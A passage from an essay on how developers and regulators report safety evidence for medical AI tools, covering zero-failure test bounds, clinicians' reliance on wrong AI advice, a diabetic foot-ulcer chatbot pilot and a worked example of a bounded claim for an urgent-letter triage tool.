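More than half of the summaries therefore omit the sample size. Where one was given, the median was 300, and even 300 independent trials without a failure would only bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1%. The 195 safety assessments may also reassure readers more than they should, because Lin and colleagues' examples include tests of electrical safety and of materials that touch the patient. Such tests provide no evidence about how often the software gives a wrong answer. Safety assessments were also reported less often over time, for 36.8% of the devices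 authorised before 2021 and 13.4% of later ones.

A manufacturer may have run a test even if the summary doesn't report it. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the FDA requires companies to include confidence intervals when they submit an AI device, so the regulator may see figures that the public doesn't. A hospital that has only the summary can't check those figures.

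Abulibdeh and colleagues looked outside the summaries for evidence on the 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched for publications and followed the links to registered trials on the FDA's summary pages. They found trials for 34 devices, posted results for 12 and patient outcomes for three. They acknowledge that missing public evidence doesn't necessarily mean poor oversight. But the title of their paper, which includes "3 actually tested on patient outcomes", presents the number they found as the total. That is an overclaim, and the alarming conclusion doesn't justify it. The count would leave out any trial that the summary page didn't link to and the publication search missed.

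### What wrong advice does to clinicians

In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong advice from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

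When the tool's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. To learn how well a clinician's check works, a hospital therefore has to measure the clinician's accuracy while the tool is showing a wrong answer. The clinician's accuracy when working alone would make the check look much better than it is.

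The ten correct suggestions were, in effect, a small test without a failure. Such a test gives an upper bound of 26% on the error rate, and the rate in the next 40 was 30%. All the readers saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of their trust came from them. The product was simulated and was wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

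More recent studies have similar but less precise results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without help, while correct advice made them ten times as likely to decide correctly. The tenfold figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability that starts above 10% can't rise tenfold. Reliance is only a problem when the advice is wrong, and a clinician who ignored every suggestion would also lose the good ones.

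In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed blood diseases, saw a model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, the odds that their own answer stayed the same or got worse were 46 times as high. The 95% interval runs from 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though there is good evidence that it exists. The outcome also includes physicians who kept a good answer and rightly ignored the model. Showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect.

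All these experiments concern advice about individual patients, and none varied what the developers had told clinicians about the tool's safety. A clerk who has read "the tool does not miss urgent letters" may well skim the routine pile faster, but the evidence described here does not show this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a related worry, that a chatbot's fluent language makes people trust it too much, as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it found.

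A hospital could test the effect of assurances quite cheaply. It could give the brochure to a random half of its clerks and the bounded claim to the rest, then compare how many planted urgent letters each group found.

### A claim limited to its test conditions

*From risk classification to clinical action* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report a clean result without overstating it. The pilot tested five public chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4, on preventing foot ulcers in people with diabetes. Each chatbot read the records of the same 20 patients, sorted them into four risk categories and recommended follow-up care. A panel of five experts set the correct answers, and the researchers fixed the scoring rules, before any chatbot received a case.

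All five chatbots put all 20 patients in the right category, but 12 of their 100 answers disagreed with the panel about whether, where or how urgently to refer the patient. The researchers also ran four of the cases two more times with each chatbot, which brought the total to 140 answers. Two clinicians reviewed the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and found no harmful recommendations or major safety errors.

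Wen and colleagues limit this result to the recorded test conditions and add that "this absence of observed events does not establish safety in routine clinical use." They also explain that the conditions were favourable because they had translated and tidied the records, left out patients with active ulcers or unclear examination results, and told the chatbots not to invent findings, all of which removed opportunities for a dangerous mistake.

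The study also treats the patient as the unit of analysis, which avoids a misleading bound. If the 140 answers were independent, the upper bound on the rate of major safety errors would be 2.1%. But each chatbot was tested on only 20 patients, and no errors in 20 gives an upper bound of 13.9%. The study could have included that figure, since it does give an interval for the risk categories, where 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with an accuracy as low as 83.9%.

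The pilot used a balanced sample of five patients from each risk category, but the two lower categories made up three-quarters of the eligible patients. Those two categories also produced 11 of the 12 answers with a referral disagreement, so weighting each category by its share of eligible patients raises the rate of disagreement from 12% to about 16%. Wen and colleagues warn that the unweighted figure may be too favourable, but they chose not to publish a weighted estimate because they hadn't planned one and each category had only five patients.

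The paper's claim of "no major safety errors" depends on what the reviewers counted as major. The scoring rules count an error as major if it could increase the risk of an ulcer or delay care. For one patient, four of the five chatbots left out a routine referral for foot care or specialist education, and a stricter reviewer might have counted these omissions as major. The paper also sensibly recommends that clinicians supervise any such system, but the pilot provides no evidence that supervision would catch the errors, because no clinician used the chatbots' answers to treat anyone.

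Another useful habit is to write down what a result doesn't support. Zhu and Chang list each kind of result in their simulator study next to an inference that readers must not draw from it. For example, their clean result in 20 components doesn't mean that their procedure never raises a false alarm. However, they label a result that meets their 20% limit "SAFETY CONFIRMED", which leaves out the limit for anyone who copies only the label into a slide.

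### Objections to bounded wording

A manager who reads that a tool may miss 1 in 13 urgent letters may refuse to buy it, even if it would find letters that the hospital now misses. That would be a serious loss, because some tools do help. The trial report that cites the study of 50 physicians also cites one in which a language model significantly improved physicians' decisions about treatment. The developers can avoid this loss and still report the bound if they also report how well the hospital does without the tool.

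The fairest comparison tests the tool and the clerks on the same letters. Suppose clerks working without the tool miss six of the 60 urgent letters, while the tool misses none. The two disagree on six letters, and the tool is right each time. If both were equally likely to miss a letter, the tool would be right on all six only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). This is good evidence that the tool does better than the clerks on such letters, even though a test on 60 letters can't show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If the clerks missed only three, the figure would be 12.5%, which is much weaker evidence. Both figures assume that the letters are independent.

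Comparing error rates from different sets of cases is much less reliable, as the comparison of AI-written notes with published human averages showed. Even when the cases are the same, two figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing. In the foot-ulcer pilot, pairs of experts agreed on 77% of referral decisions before discussing them, while the chatbots matched the final standard on 89% of decisions about whether to refer. This doesn't show that the chatbots beat the experts, because the experts were choosing among four options and also wrote the standard.

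Doctors are rarely asked for an upper confidence bound, as developers may point out, but they are accountable in other ways. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) notes that American physicians need a licence, owe loyalty to their patients and must take reasonable care, duties that don't bind a machine. These duties don't show how often doctors miss urgent letters, so there is good reason to measure current care as well as the tool. A fault in the tool can also affect every hospital that runs the same version, whereas one doctor's blind spot mostly affects that doctor's patients.

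The objection that readers misread intervals is harder to answer. Some will read "at most 7.6%" as a forecast, or as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. But leaving the bound out can also mislead, because readers may take "missed none" to mean a miss rate of zero. Developers can reduce the confusion by giving the counts first, writing "1 in 13" instead of a percentage, and saying that the bound is a limit, not a forecast. The bound also has to be high enough. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* warns that overly narrow intervals lead to overconfidence, and the letter tool's original 4.9% would be an example.

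### The letter tool's claim in full

Where there is room for only one sentence, the developers could write: "In our test, the tool missed none of 60 urgent letters about adults, but it could still miss up to about 1 in 13." The full claim needs a paragraph:

> We tested version V of the tool on 60 urgent referral letters about adults, five from each of 12 clinics, and our reviewer found no misses. We are 95% confident that version V misses fewer than about 1 in 13 urgent letters about adults from these clinics. This figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and it assumes that our reviewer catches at least nine in ten misses and that results within a clinic have a correlation of at most 0.2. It applies only to the settings and kinds of letters we tested. We tested no urgent letters about children, so a person should read all letters about them. We have not measured how many of the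 tool's misses hospital staff would catch.
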